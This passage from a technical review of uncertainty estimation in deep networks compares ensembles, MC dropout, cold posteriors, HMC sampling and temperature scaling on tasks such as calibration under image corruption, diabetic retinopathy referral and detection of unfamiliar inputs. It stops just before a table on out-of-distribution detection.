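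Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less than those of an ensemble of narrow networks. In an experiment with fully connected networks on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. A general fall in variance does not harm the ranking if familiar images still have lower variance than unfamiliar ones, but a threshold chosen for a narrower network may no longer separate them.

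Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one, switching off a different set of weights for each. Training selected sets that differed as much as possible while keeping the loss low. The ten networks disagreed almost as much as ten trained separately. One network can therefore contain varied parts, but because the method searched for variety, the result doesn't establish that averaging over those parts caused the fall in uncertainty. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

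A second experiment used large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks normally average their features over the whole image before classifying it. Kirsch removed that step to get separate predictions for up to 49 parts of the image, and used their mutual information to decide which images to reject. This generally gave better accuracy and cross-entropy on the accepted images than using the original networks' softmax entropy, but worse calibration. Temperature scaling removed much of the advantage.

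Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the size of both the training set and the network. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10. With more than about a thousand training images, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, fell as the training set grew, as it should, and was higher on average for misclassified test images than for correctly classified ones. With fewer images, it fell as the training set shrank, even though the networks had less evidence, and it no longer distinguished errors from correct answers.

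In further experiments, large fully connected networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images had low mutual information, both with ensembles and with MC dropout. Using mutual information to detect house numbers gave an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that these unfamiliar images tended to have less uncertainty than the familiar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on many images. Detection worked well with large networks and plenty of data, which is the usual situation for a deployed image classifier.

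Fellaji and Pennerath also treat it as a failure that uncertainty fell as networks grew, because more weights should allow more ways to fit the data. This is weaker evidence of a failure than the low uncertainty with little data, because many settings of the weights can produce the same predictions. Foong and colleagues note that with suitably scaled priors, even moderately wide Bayesian networks closely resemble their infinitely wide limit, so extra width need not add uncertainty about the predictions.

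### Variance that a regression network predicts

In regression, "predicted variance" often means a number that a single network outputs, which is different from the spread across several networks. For an input $x$, such as a photograph of a face, the network outputs an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the person's age and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ that describes how far the true age is likely to be from it. Training usually minimises

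$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x),$$

where $y$ is the true age. The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a variance that is too large. For a fixed estimate, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error on inputs of that kind. The variance is therefore a learned guess about the size of the network's errors, and it can be wrong like any other output.

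A small predicted variance can result from overfitting. If a flexible network predicts its training ages to within 0.1 years, the loss is lowest at a variance of about 0.01. Its errors on new faces might be around five years, but it was not trained to predict a larger variance. The variance it predicts for an unfamiliar input, such as a drawing of a face, is also only an extrapolation from the training photographs.

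The loss can also prevent the network from correcting its mistakes. Its slope with respect to the estimate is

$$\frac{\mu(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Suppose the network's age estimate is off by 3 years for one face, with a predicted variance of 9, and by 0.3 years for another, with a predicted variance of 0.09. The slopes of the loss with respect to predicted age are 0.33 and 3.3 in size, so the smaller error affects training ten times as strongly. The network may keep predicting a large variance for the first face when it could have learned to estimate the age accurately. In that case, the variance reflects a failure of training as well as real noise in the data. Weighting each example's loss by its predicted variance, treated as a constant, restores the slope of ordinary squared error and avoids this problem.

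An ensemble of such networks provides both kinds of variance, and the total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the estimates. If three networks estimate ages of 30, 31 and 32, each with a variance of 4, the total is 4 + 0.67 = 4.67, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 years. If the person is actually 45, the average estimate is more than six standard deviations too low, even though both parts of the variance are small.

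### When does agreement indicate correctness?

Agreement between networks does carry some information about accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and counted how often they predicted different labels for the same test images. This requires no true labels, yet the disagreement rate was close to the test error. The following figures are averages for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

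| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random start and training images | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Random start only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of training images only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

Networks trained on the same images disagreed with each other somewhat less often than they made errors, as would happen if the shared data led them to make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues had expected a much larger gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate.

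They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Consider all the images that a share $q$ of networks would label "cat" and the rest "dog". Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these images really are cats. A random network is wrong on the cats with probability $1-q$ and on the dogs with probability $q$, so its error rate is

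$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$, the disagreement and error rates are both 0.18. If only 70% of these images were cats, the disagreement rate would still be 0.18, but the error rate would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

Even when the disagreement rate equals the error rate, two networks that agree can both be wrong. With two classes, exactly one network is wrong whenever they disagree, so if each has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and they disagree at a rate of $D$, both are wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon - D/2$ of the images. When $D$ equals $\varepsilon$, this is half of each network's errors. For example, two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images and disagree on 10% are both wrong on 5%, whereas independent errors would overlap on only 1%. The equality also holds only across a whole set of images. Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement is higher or lower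 than the error rate on many individual images, and that these differences largely cancel out.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) reply that the proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of calibration. If all the networks label a group of images "cat", calibration requires all those images to be cats. The theorem therefore assumes that the networks make no unanimous errors, but a user who sees a small variance would want to know whether that is true.

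Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement depends only on the averaged prediction. If $\bar p_k(x)$ is the share of networks that choose class $k$ for image $x$, the expected disagreement is the average over images of

$$1 - \sum_k \bar p_k(x)^2.$$

The disagreement rate is the error rate that the averaged prediction implies. The same formula works for the softmax output of a single calibrated network, so the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, including ambiguity in the images, and doesn't isolate uncertainty about the weights.

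In their reply, Kirsch and Gal tested calibration by training 25 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which defeats the purpose of estimating the error without them.

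This criticism weakens the explanation for the relationship more than the evidence that it exists. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiment, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested networks on different combinations of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and found that the two rates stayed close for many of them. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, however, the rates did not match for three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Disagreement can therefore help rank images by risk, but an engineer who wants to know how often unanimous networks are wrong has to label some of the images on which they agree.

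## Does more exact Bayesian inference give more reliable uncertainty?

A more accurate approximation of the posterior could capture uncertainty that mean-field variational inference and MC dropout can miss. But even the exact posterior depends on a prior and a likelihood, which engineers choose largely for convenience. If those are poor, a more accurate posterior may not improve the predictions. Researchers have tested whether it does by sampling the posteriors of small networks far more carefully than is usually practical.

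### Sharpening the posterior

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their sampler takes ordinary gradient steps but adds random noise to each one, so the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one solution. They averaged the predictions of 27 networks collected along the way. This average was worse than a single ordinarily trained network. It became better than the single network only when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

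$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \left(p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\right)^{1/T}.$$

This temperature changes the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which rescales a network's logits. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the posterior's peak, which is where ordinary training ends up. Researchers call a sharpened posterior a cold posterior.

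Setting $T$ to 0.1 is like counting every training image ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. In the earlier ape-and-bear example, it would make the posterior from ten images as certain as one from 100. The probability of "ape" for the polar bear would fall from 0.24 to 0.05 without any new evidence.

On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy, cross-entropy, the Brier score and ECE, and the benefit persisted down to 0.0001. A network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had sharpened their posteriors, sometimes by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that worked well without sharpening.

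These results are surprising because the exact posterior gives the best expected predictions when the prior and the likelihood are correct. Inaccurate sampling could have explained them, so the researchers tested the sampler on artificial data generated from the prior and the network, where a temperature of 1 must be best on average. The sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both predicted best at that temperature. The test used tiny fully connected networks, so it is weaker evidence about the ResNet, but checks on the ResNet itself also found accurate sampling. The researchers concluded that the prior was at least partly responsible.

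### Why might sharpening help?

Data augmentation is one possible explanation for the benefit of sharpening the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues trained the ResNet on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph, as most engineers do. The copies contain some extra information, but the likelihood counts each photograph only once, so the posterior may be wider than it should be. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the original code without augmentation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), and the benefit disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test on a modified ResNet and concluded that the benefit remained, though they called the result "slightly inconclusive". Izmailov and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing near-optimal performance at a temperature of 1, which means no sharpening.

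Augmentation cannot explain the effect in the film-review network, which used none. When Izmailov and colleagues sampled that network with HMC, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood, contrary to the 2020 result. They used a different sampler and a much narrower prior, and either difference might explain the disagreement. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that accounting for augmentation does not entirely remove the effect in some models.

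Other explanations concern the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate label noise in datasets such as CIFAR-10. A second person labelling the same photographs would nearly always give the same answers, and a lower temperature can express this belief better.

Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that the way people build these datasets makes the labels unusually clean. Suppose the builders keep a photograph only if three people independently give it the same label. If each person chooses label $y$ with probability $p_y$, all three choose it with probability $p_y^3$, so the loss is $-3\log p_y$. A likelihood that treats the label as one person's answer therefore counts only a third of the evidence. Cubing the likelihood corrects this and is close to using a temperature of 1/3.

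Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual softmax likelihood is at fault, because it gives engineers no way to specify how noisy they think the labels are. According to the *Primer*, modelling label noise correctly reduces the benefit of sharpening but does not eliminate it.

Clean labels cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10 when Izmailov and colleagues turned off data augmentation, even though the labels were just as clean. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found that lower temperatures went with better performance in Bayesian Q-learning on simplified Atari games, where the network learns the value of actions from rewards and there are no human labels to curate.

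The prior is a third possible explanation for the benefit of sharpening. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for the ResNet from its prior, each network put most CIFAR-10 photographs into just a few classes, so the prior favours implausible functions. Changing the prior's width did not remove the benefit of sharpening, but the *Primer* reports that priors allowing occasional large weights reduce it. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC outperformed ordinary training at every prior width they tried. Three families of prior gave similar accuracies on film reviews, between 86.3% and 86.9%.

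*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood makes sharpening beneficial only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. Undercounted copies, overstated label noise and an implausible prior could all cause such underfitting. On this view, tuning the temperature amounts to choosing a more suitable prior and likelihood. The explanations are therefore compatible, and their relative importance probably differs between networks.

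### What near-exact sampling found

HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape, where lower ground means higher posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point under a rule that corrects for errors along the path. Each step requires computing a gradient over the entire training set.

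Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a 20-layer ResNet with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and no augmentation. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, or about an hour on 512 specialised processors. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in total. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the training set, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50.

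The table below compares the methods on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The last column gives the distance between each method's probabilities and HMC's on ordinary images, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences over the classes, averaged over images. For HMC, the distance is between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images | Distance from HMC |
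|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Sampling with noisy gradients | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |

On ordinary images, HMC had the best accuracy and the best likelihood, without sharpening. This is good evidence that a Bayesian average can outperform ordinary training when the sampling is accurate. However, the comparison left out augmentation, which puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage. Wenzel and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-20 reached 92.2% with augmentation, compared with HMC's 89.6% without it, although the ResNet-20 also had about 9,000 more training images and a different kind of normalisation.

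More exact inference gave better predictions overall but not the best-calibrated ones. The ordinary network had the worst ECE, while HMC, the ensemble and variational inference had similar ECEs. HMC's confidence on CIFAR-10 tended to be lower than its accuracy, while the confidence of the ensemble and variational inference matched their accuracy more closely.

HMC was also only slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. The confidence of its averaged prediction separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. A method based on distances between features scored higher on both tests, with 0.991 for house numbers and 0.882 for CIFAR-100.

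The sampled networks were often much more confident than their average prediction. For some test images, the probability of the correct class swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as the chain progressed. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the width of the prior mattered so little, since a wider prior can make each network more overconfident without making the average overconfident.

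Even this much computation doesn't guarantee an exact posterior. The chains gave similar predictions for most images, but some weights had clearly different distributions across chains. HMC could also have missed whole regions of the posterior.

### Why HMC failed on damaged images

HMC lost its advantage on damaged images, where it was no more accurate than a single ordinary network and much less accurate than the approximations that need less computation. The gap was largest for some kinds of severe damage, such as the highest level of pixelation, where HMC classified 44% of images correctly and an ordinary network 69%.

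Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In the MNIST handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, each corner pixel has its own weight $w$ into every unit of the first layer. Training always multiplies this weight by zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever its value. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

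$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w).$$

The posterior for this weight is the same as the prior, so every sampled network receives a random value for it. This does no harm while the pixel stays black. But suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and a fault in the scanner gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5. In each sampled network, they add a random amount to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$, which could easily exceed the digit's own contribution. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero, so the same fault adds nothing.

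The problem here comes from the prior, not from an error in HMC's computation. The training digits don't determine what a bright corner means. Under the prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as any other, whereas a person would expect it to be irrelevant.

The problem extends to any combination of inputs that never varies in training. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random value from the prior and affects the prediction once noise makes the pixels unequal.

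Convolutional networks are vulnerable in this second way. A filter moves across the whole image, so no weight belongs to a corner pixel alone. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so some combinations of them hardly vary in any training patch. Izmailov and colleagues found that filters sampled by HMC kept the prior's spread in these directions, while ordinary training brought the filters close to zero there. This fits the finding that noise, which breaks the usual relations between neighbouring pixels, harmed the Bayesian networks most, while rotation and shearing, which largely preserve those relations, did much less damage.

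Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay pushes these weights towards zero in every member. They are therefore robust here because they depart from the posterior. Similarly, in the earlier study, the noisy-gradient samplers whose predicted classes matched HMC's more often on damaged images tended to be less accurate on those images.

If the prior is at fault, a better prior should help. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer a Gaussian prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs (or patches, for a convolutional network), $\alpha$ sets the prior's overall width and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This prior tightly constrains the weights in directions where the inputs hardly vary. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it made HMC competitive with a deep ensemble on damaged images, although HMC remained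 worse than an ordinary network when the contrast changed. On MNIST, the new prior alone did not help a convolutional network much. Sharpening was less effective. It helped with some kinds of noise but worsened the MNIST results for changes in brightness, with little gain on average.

### When no available model is right

In the corner-pixel example, the posterior stays too wide, but it can also become too narrow when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the weights matches the true probabilities. More data then make the posterior concentrate on the best available setting, even though that setting is wrong.

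Suppose 70% of a group of indistinguishable photographs show cats, but a model has only two possible settings, which give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the average log-likelihoods per training image under these settings. If both were equally plausible before training, then after $n$ images

$$\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid \mathcal{D})}{p(\theta_2 \mid \mathcal{D})} = \exp\left(n(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\right).$$

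With exactly 70% cats in the training set, $\ell_1 = -0.765$ and $\ell_2 = -0.795$. The difference is small, but it is multiplied by the number of images:

| Training images | Posterior probability of the 0.9 setting | Predicted probability of "cat" | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.000 |

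With ten images, the averaged prediction is almost exactly right because the two settings' errors offset each other. With 1,000 images, the variance is near zero and the prediction is 0.2 too high. The calculation is exact, so better sampling could not help. The variance correctly reflects how little doubt remains about which setting is better, but neither setting is correct.

Sharpening would make this example worse, since a temperature of 0.1 with 100 images gives the same result as 1,000 images. A temperature of 10 would bring the prediction back to 0.69. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians have studied temperatures above 1 for this purpose. Whether a posterior needs sharpening or softening therefore depends on how the model is wrong.

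A large convolutional network can represent far more functions than this toy model, so it is less likely to lack good weights for familiar images. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this kind of misspecification cannot explain HMC's failure on damaged images. The model contained a reasonable solution, since ordinary training found weights that performed much better on those images.

### Larger networks and the spread of an ensemble

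HMC requires so much computation that this kind of comparison has been limited to small networks. Work on larger networks relies on approximations, which can still be useful. Wieczorek and colleagues used variational inference with independent weights to train a vision transformer, ViT-Base, to classify CIFAR-100. They measured the share of test images that the network could classify with an error rate of 1%. Setting every weight to its mean gave 52.8%, and temperature scaling lowered this to 51.9%. Averaging the predictions of four sampled networks gave 56.0%.

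The same approach did not help a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the share was 23.7% with the mean weights and 23.0% with four samples. The single-pass calculation of the spread did slightly better, at 23.8%. Bayesian averaging can therefore improve the ranking of answers in a large network, but the benefit varies. Since both experiments used the same simple approximation, they don't show whether a more exact posterior would have done better.

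The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ only in the randomness of training, whereas a Bayesian posterior reflects limited data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much limited data and training randomness each contribute to the disagreement between networks. They made several versions of a training set by randomly weighting the images, then trained several networks on each version with different random seeds, which set the initial network weights and the order of the images. They then split the total mutual information as Kirsch did for groups of networks, with one group for each version of the training set. The dataset component is the disagreement between datasets after averaging over seeds, and the seed component is the average disagreement between seeds. The third column below gives the typical size of the dataset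 component relative to the seed component. The last column gives the rank correlation between the seed component and the mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Task | Seeds per dataset | Datasets relative to seeds | Correlation with ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 10 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

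Randomness in training contributed more than the choice of data in every task, and ordinary ensembles reproduced the training component well. On CIFAR-10, the choice of data accounted for only about a sixth of the total. Even this may be an overestimate, because an average over a few seeds varies by chance. When disagreements are small, the data's measured share would be about 0.10 with ten seeds and 0.25 with four even if the choice of data had no effect.

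Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of epistemic uncertainty. They prove that, with enough data, total epistemic uncertainty matches the Bayesian mutual information, assuming that the model is correct and that the data determine a single best setting of the weights. Under those assumptions, perfect training would reach the same solution from every seed, so the seed component would be zero. The theorem therefore gives little support for treating disagreement between seeds as Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates also acknowledge that its assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

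They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble makes the averaged prediction more stable, but Kirsch's grouped ensembles showed that networks can still disagree about a photograph when their average is stable. Labelled photographs of similar animals could resolve that disagreement.

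## How do softmax and Bayesian uncertainty compare on the same tasks?

A fair comparison tests both approaches on the same images with similar networks. If it measures calibration, it should also apply temperature scaling to the softmax network. Otherwise a Bayesian method may look better calibrated only because averaging lowers confidence, which temperature scaling can do with little extra computation. Studies differ in whether they apply it, and their results also depend on whether the task is to report accurate probabilities, abstain on likely errors or detect unfamiliar inputs.

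### Calibration on damaged images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, and tested the models on the original images and on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They compared two baselines, plain softmax and temperature-scaled softmax, with MC dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer versions of both, and deep ensembles of ten networks.

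On ordinary and lightly damaged images, temperature scaling had a low ECE, similar to that of the other methods. The table shows the spread of ECE across the damaged test sets, using the lower and upper quartiles.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
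| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on damaged images and more than halved the median ECE on CIFAR-10. But its advantage shrank where calibration was worst, while the ensemble stayed fairly well calibrated. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was less than half that of temperature scaling.

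A likely reason is that a temperature rescales every image's logits by the same factor, whereas averaging lowers confidence most on images that the networks disagree about. More generally, for $M$ networks,

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k},$$

so the confidence of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the members. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy. Both effects improve the calibration of overconfident networks, but they make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident. This may be why temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10. An engineer could correct such an ensemble by fitting a temperature to its averaged probabilities, but the comparison did not include this combination.

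A lower ECE did not always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, MC dropout had a much lower median ECE than plain softmax, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 compared with 0.733). Temperature scaling had a Brier score of 0.726 and the ensemble 0.667, so only the ensemble improved substantially on plain softmax in both measures.

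The results for variational inference are harder to interpret because its CIFAR-10 network differed from the others in several ways. To make the method work, Ovadia and colleagues removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and gave distributions to the weights of only one layer in each block. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, it was the least accurate method on the ordinary test set. It had by far the best Brier score when they strongly rotated or shifted the digits, but that ranking did not hold for photographs.

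Applying the Bayesian treatment only to the last layer saved computation but lost most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference had median ECEs of 0.136 and 0.135, slightly worse than plain softmax. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout had a median ECE of 0.071, about as good as temperature scaling, while last-layer variational inference again did no better than plain softmax.

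A fitted temperature can make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also trained fully connected networks to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced some of the input categories at random. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The temperature suited the original data, but the shift changed how much correction the network needed.

These results come from ResNets. Ensembles may help less with newer architectures, since vision transformers lose calibration more slowly as image damage increases. HMC was no more accurate than an ordinary network on damaged images, so the results also don't support sampling the posterior more exactly.

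### Abstaining on likely errors

Medical screening is a natural test of abstention because a doctor can examine the images that a network is uncertain about. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They tested the networks on 53,576 photographs from a public Kaggle competition and on 1,200 from Messidor, a separate collection that they had not used in training.

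The images were ranked by the standard deviation of MC dropout's sampled probabilities, and the most uncertain ones were referred. When separating healthy eyes from those with at least mild disease, the network was right on about 87% of the Kaggle images. Referring the most uncertain 20% raised its accuracy on the rest to at least 90%.

The next table gives the AUROC on the images the network kept. This AUROC measures how well the predicted probability ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, not how well uncertainty identifies errors.

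| Test images | Disease to detect | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The softmax baseline was the same network with dropout turned off, and it referred the images with the highest softmax entropy. Leibig and colleagues did not need to fit a temperature, because with two classes a temperature cannot change the order of the images. Softmax referral improved the AUROC less than MC dropout referral did, and for mild disease it did worse than random referral at referral rates up to about 30%. Leibig and colleagues conclude that the softmax probabilities were miscalibrated and that Bayesian methods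 are necessary for referral.

That conclusion depends partly on the choice of measure. Suppose a network gives four diseased eyes probabilities of disease of 0.9, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05, and four healthy eyes 0.1, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01. The AUROC is 0.875, and the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 75%. Softmax entropy is highest for the eyes at 0.55 and 0.4. Referring those two raises the accuracy on the rest to 83% but lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because both were diseased and ranked above every healthy eye. AUROC can therefore fall even when referral removes errors. Something similar could explain part of the poor result for softmax, especially since 73% of the Kaggle images showed no disease, which would tend to keep the predicted probabilities low.

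The study also found that the entropy of MC dropout's averaged prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation of its samples. The benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging the probabilities, and measuring their spread separately added little for this task.

A doctor might also find many of the referred images difficult. With a threshold of 0.2 on the standard deviation, patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other labelled diseased accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but only about 8% of the rest.

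*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) more carefully isolated the effect of averaging by using the same trained VGG networks for its ordinary baseline and for MC dropout, which averaged 100 passes. The baseline's uncertainty came from its sigmoid output, the two-class equivalent of softmax, without temperature scaling. MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles all did better than this baseline, but MC dropout and variational inference performed worse on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones.

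The ranking of Bayesian methods can also depend on the measure. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) tested referral when the severity of disease differed between training and use, averaging each performance measure over all referral rates. MC dropout outscored a deep ensemble on AUROC in all four evaluations, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but their accuracies differed by no more than 0.1 points. An ensemble of dropout networks did better than either on both measures.

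In a more recent and broader comparison, *probly* tested 23 methods, including plain and temperature-scaled softmax, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. It scored selective prediction by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage and therefore equals one minus the AURC.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
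| Plain softmax | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Variational | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.993 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |

Plain softmax outperformed three of the five alternatives on ImageNet. The deep ensemble was the only Bayesian or near-Bayesian method in the table to outperform it on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the average error rate was 7.3% for plain softmax and 6.5% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.7% for plain softmax, 0.3% for the ensemble and 1.8% for the variational network.

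The variational network may have done so much worse on CIFAR-10 because it was set up differently. On ImageNet, the researchers started from a trained network and centred both the prior and the initial weight distribution on that network's weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained from scratch with a prior centred on zero. The good ImageNet result may therefore be due largely to the pretrained network.

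Temperature scaling does not affect accuracy, so its lower score on ImageNet must come from a worse ordering of the images. Galil and colleagues also found this effect in some networks.

Like the AURC, the score rewards accuracy as well as good ranking. If a network's error rate is $e$, a useless ranking gives a score of $1-e$ on average, and a perfect ranking gives

$$1 - e - (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

Raising accuracy from 80% to 82% would increase the area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 0.80 to 0.82 if confidence ranked predictions at random, and from 0.979 to 0.983 if it ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one. The ensemble's lead over plain softmax on ImageNet was 0.008, which is between these two gains of 0.02 and 0.004. A two-point gain in accuracy could therefore account for the whole lead, even if the ranking were no better. Excess AURC or the AUROC for failure detection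 would separate accuracy from ranking more clearly.

The comparison is also limited because each result averages only three runs. The researchers mostly took settings, such as MC dropout's dropout rate of 0.5, from the papers that introduced each method, so some methods might do better with tuning. Each method also used its own measure of total uncertainty where its original paper supplied one, so some differences may come from the measures rather than the networks.

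### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The same benchmark measured how well uncertainty separates images of known classes from images of unknown ones. For ImageNet, the "near" unknown images came from classes similar to the known ones, while the "far" images were textures and photographs of plants and animals, the latter from iNaturalist, a site where the public records wildlife. The table gives the AUROCs and adds two methods. DDU is the feature-density method described earlier, and the credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble but summarises their predictions differently.

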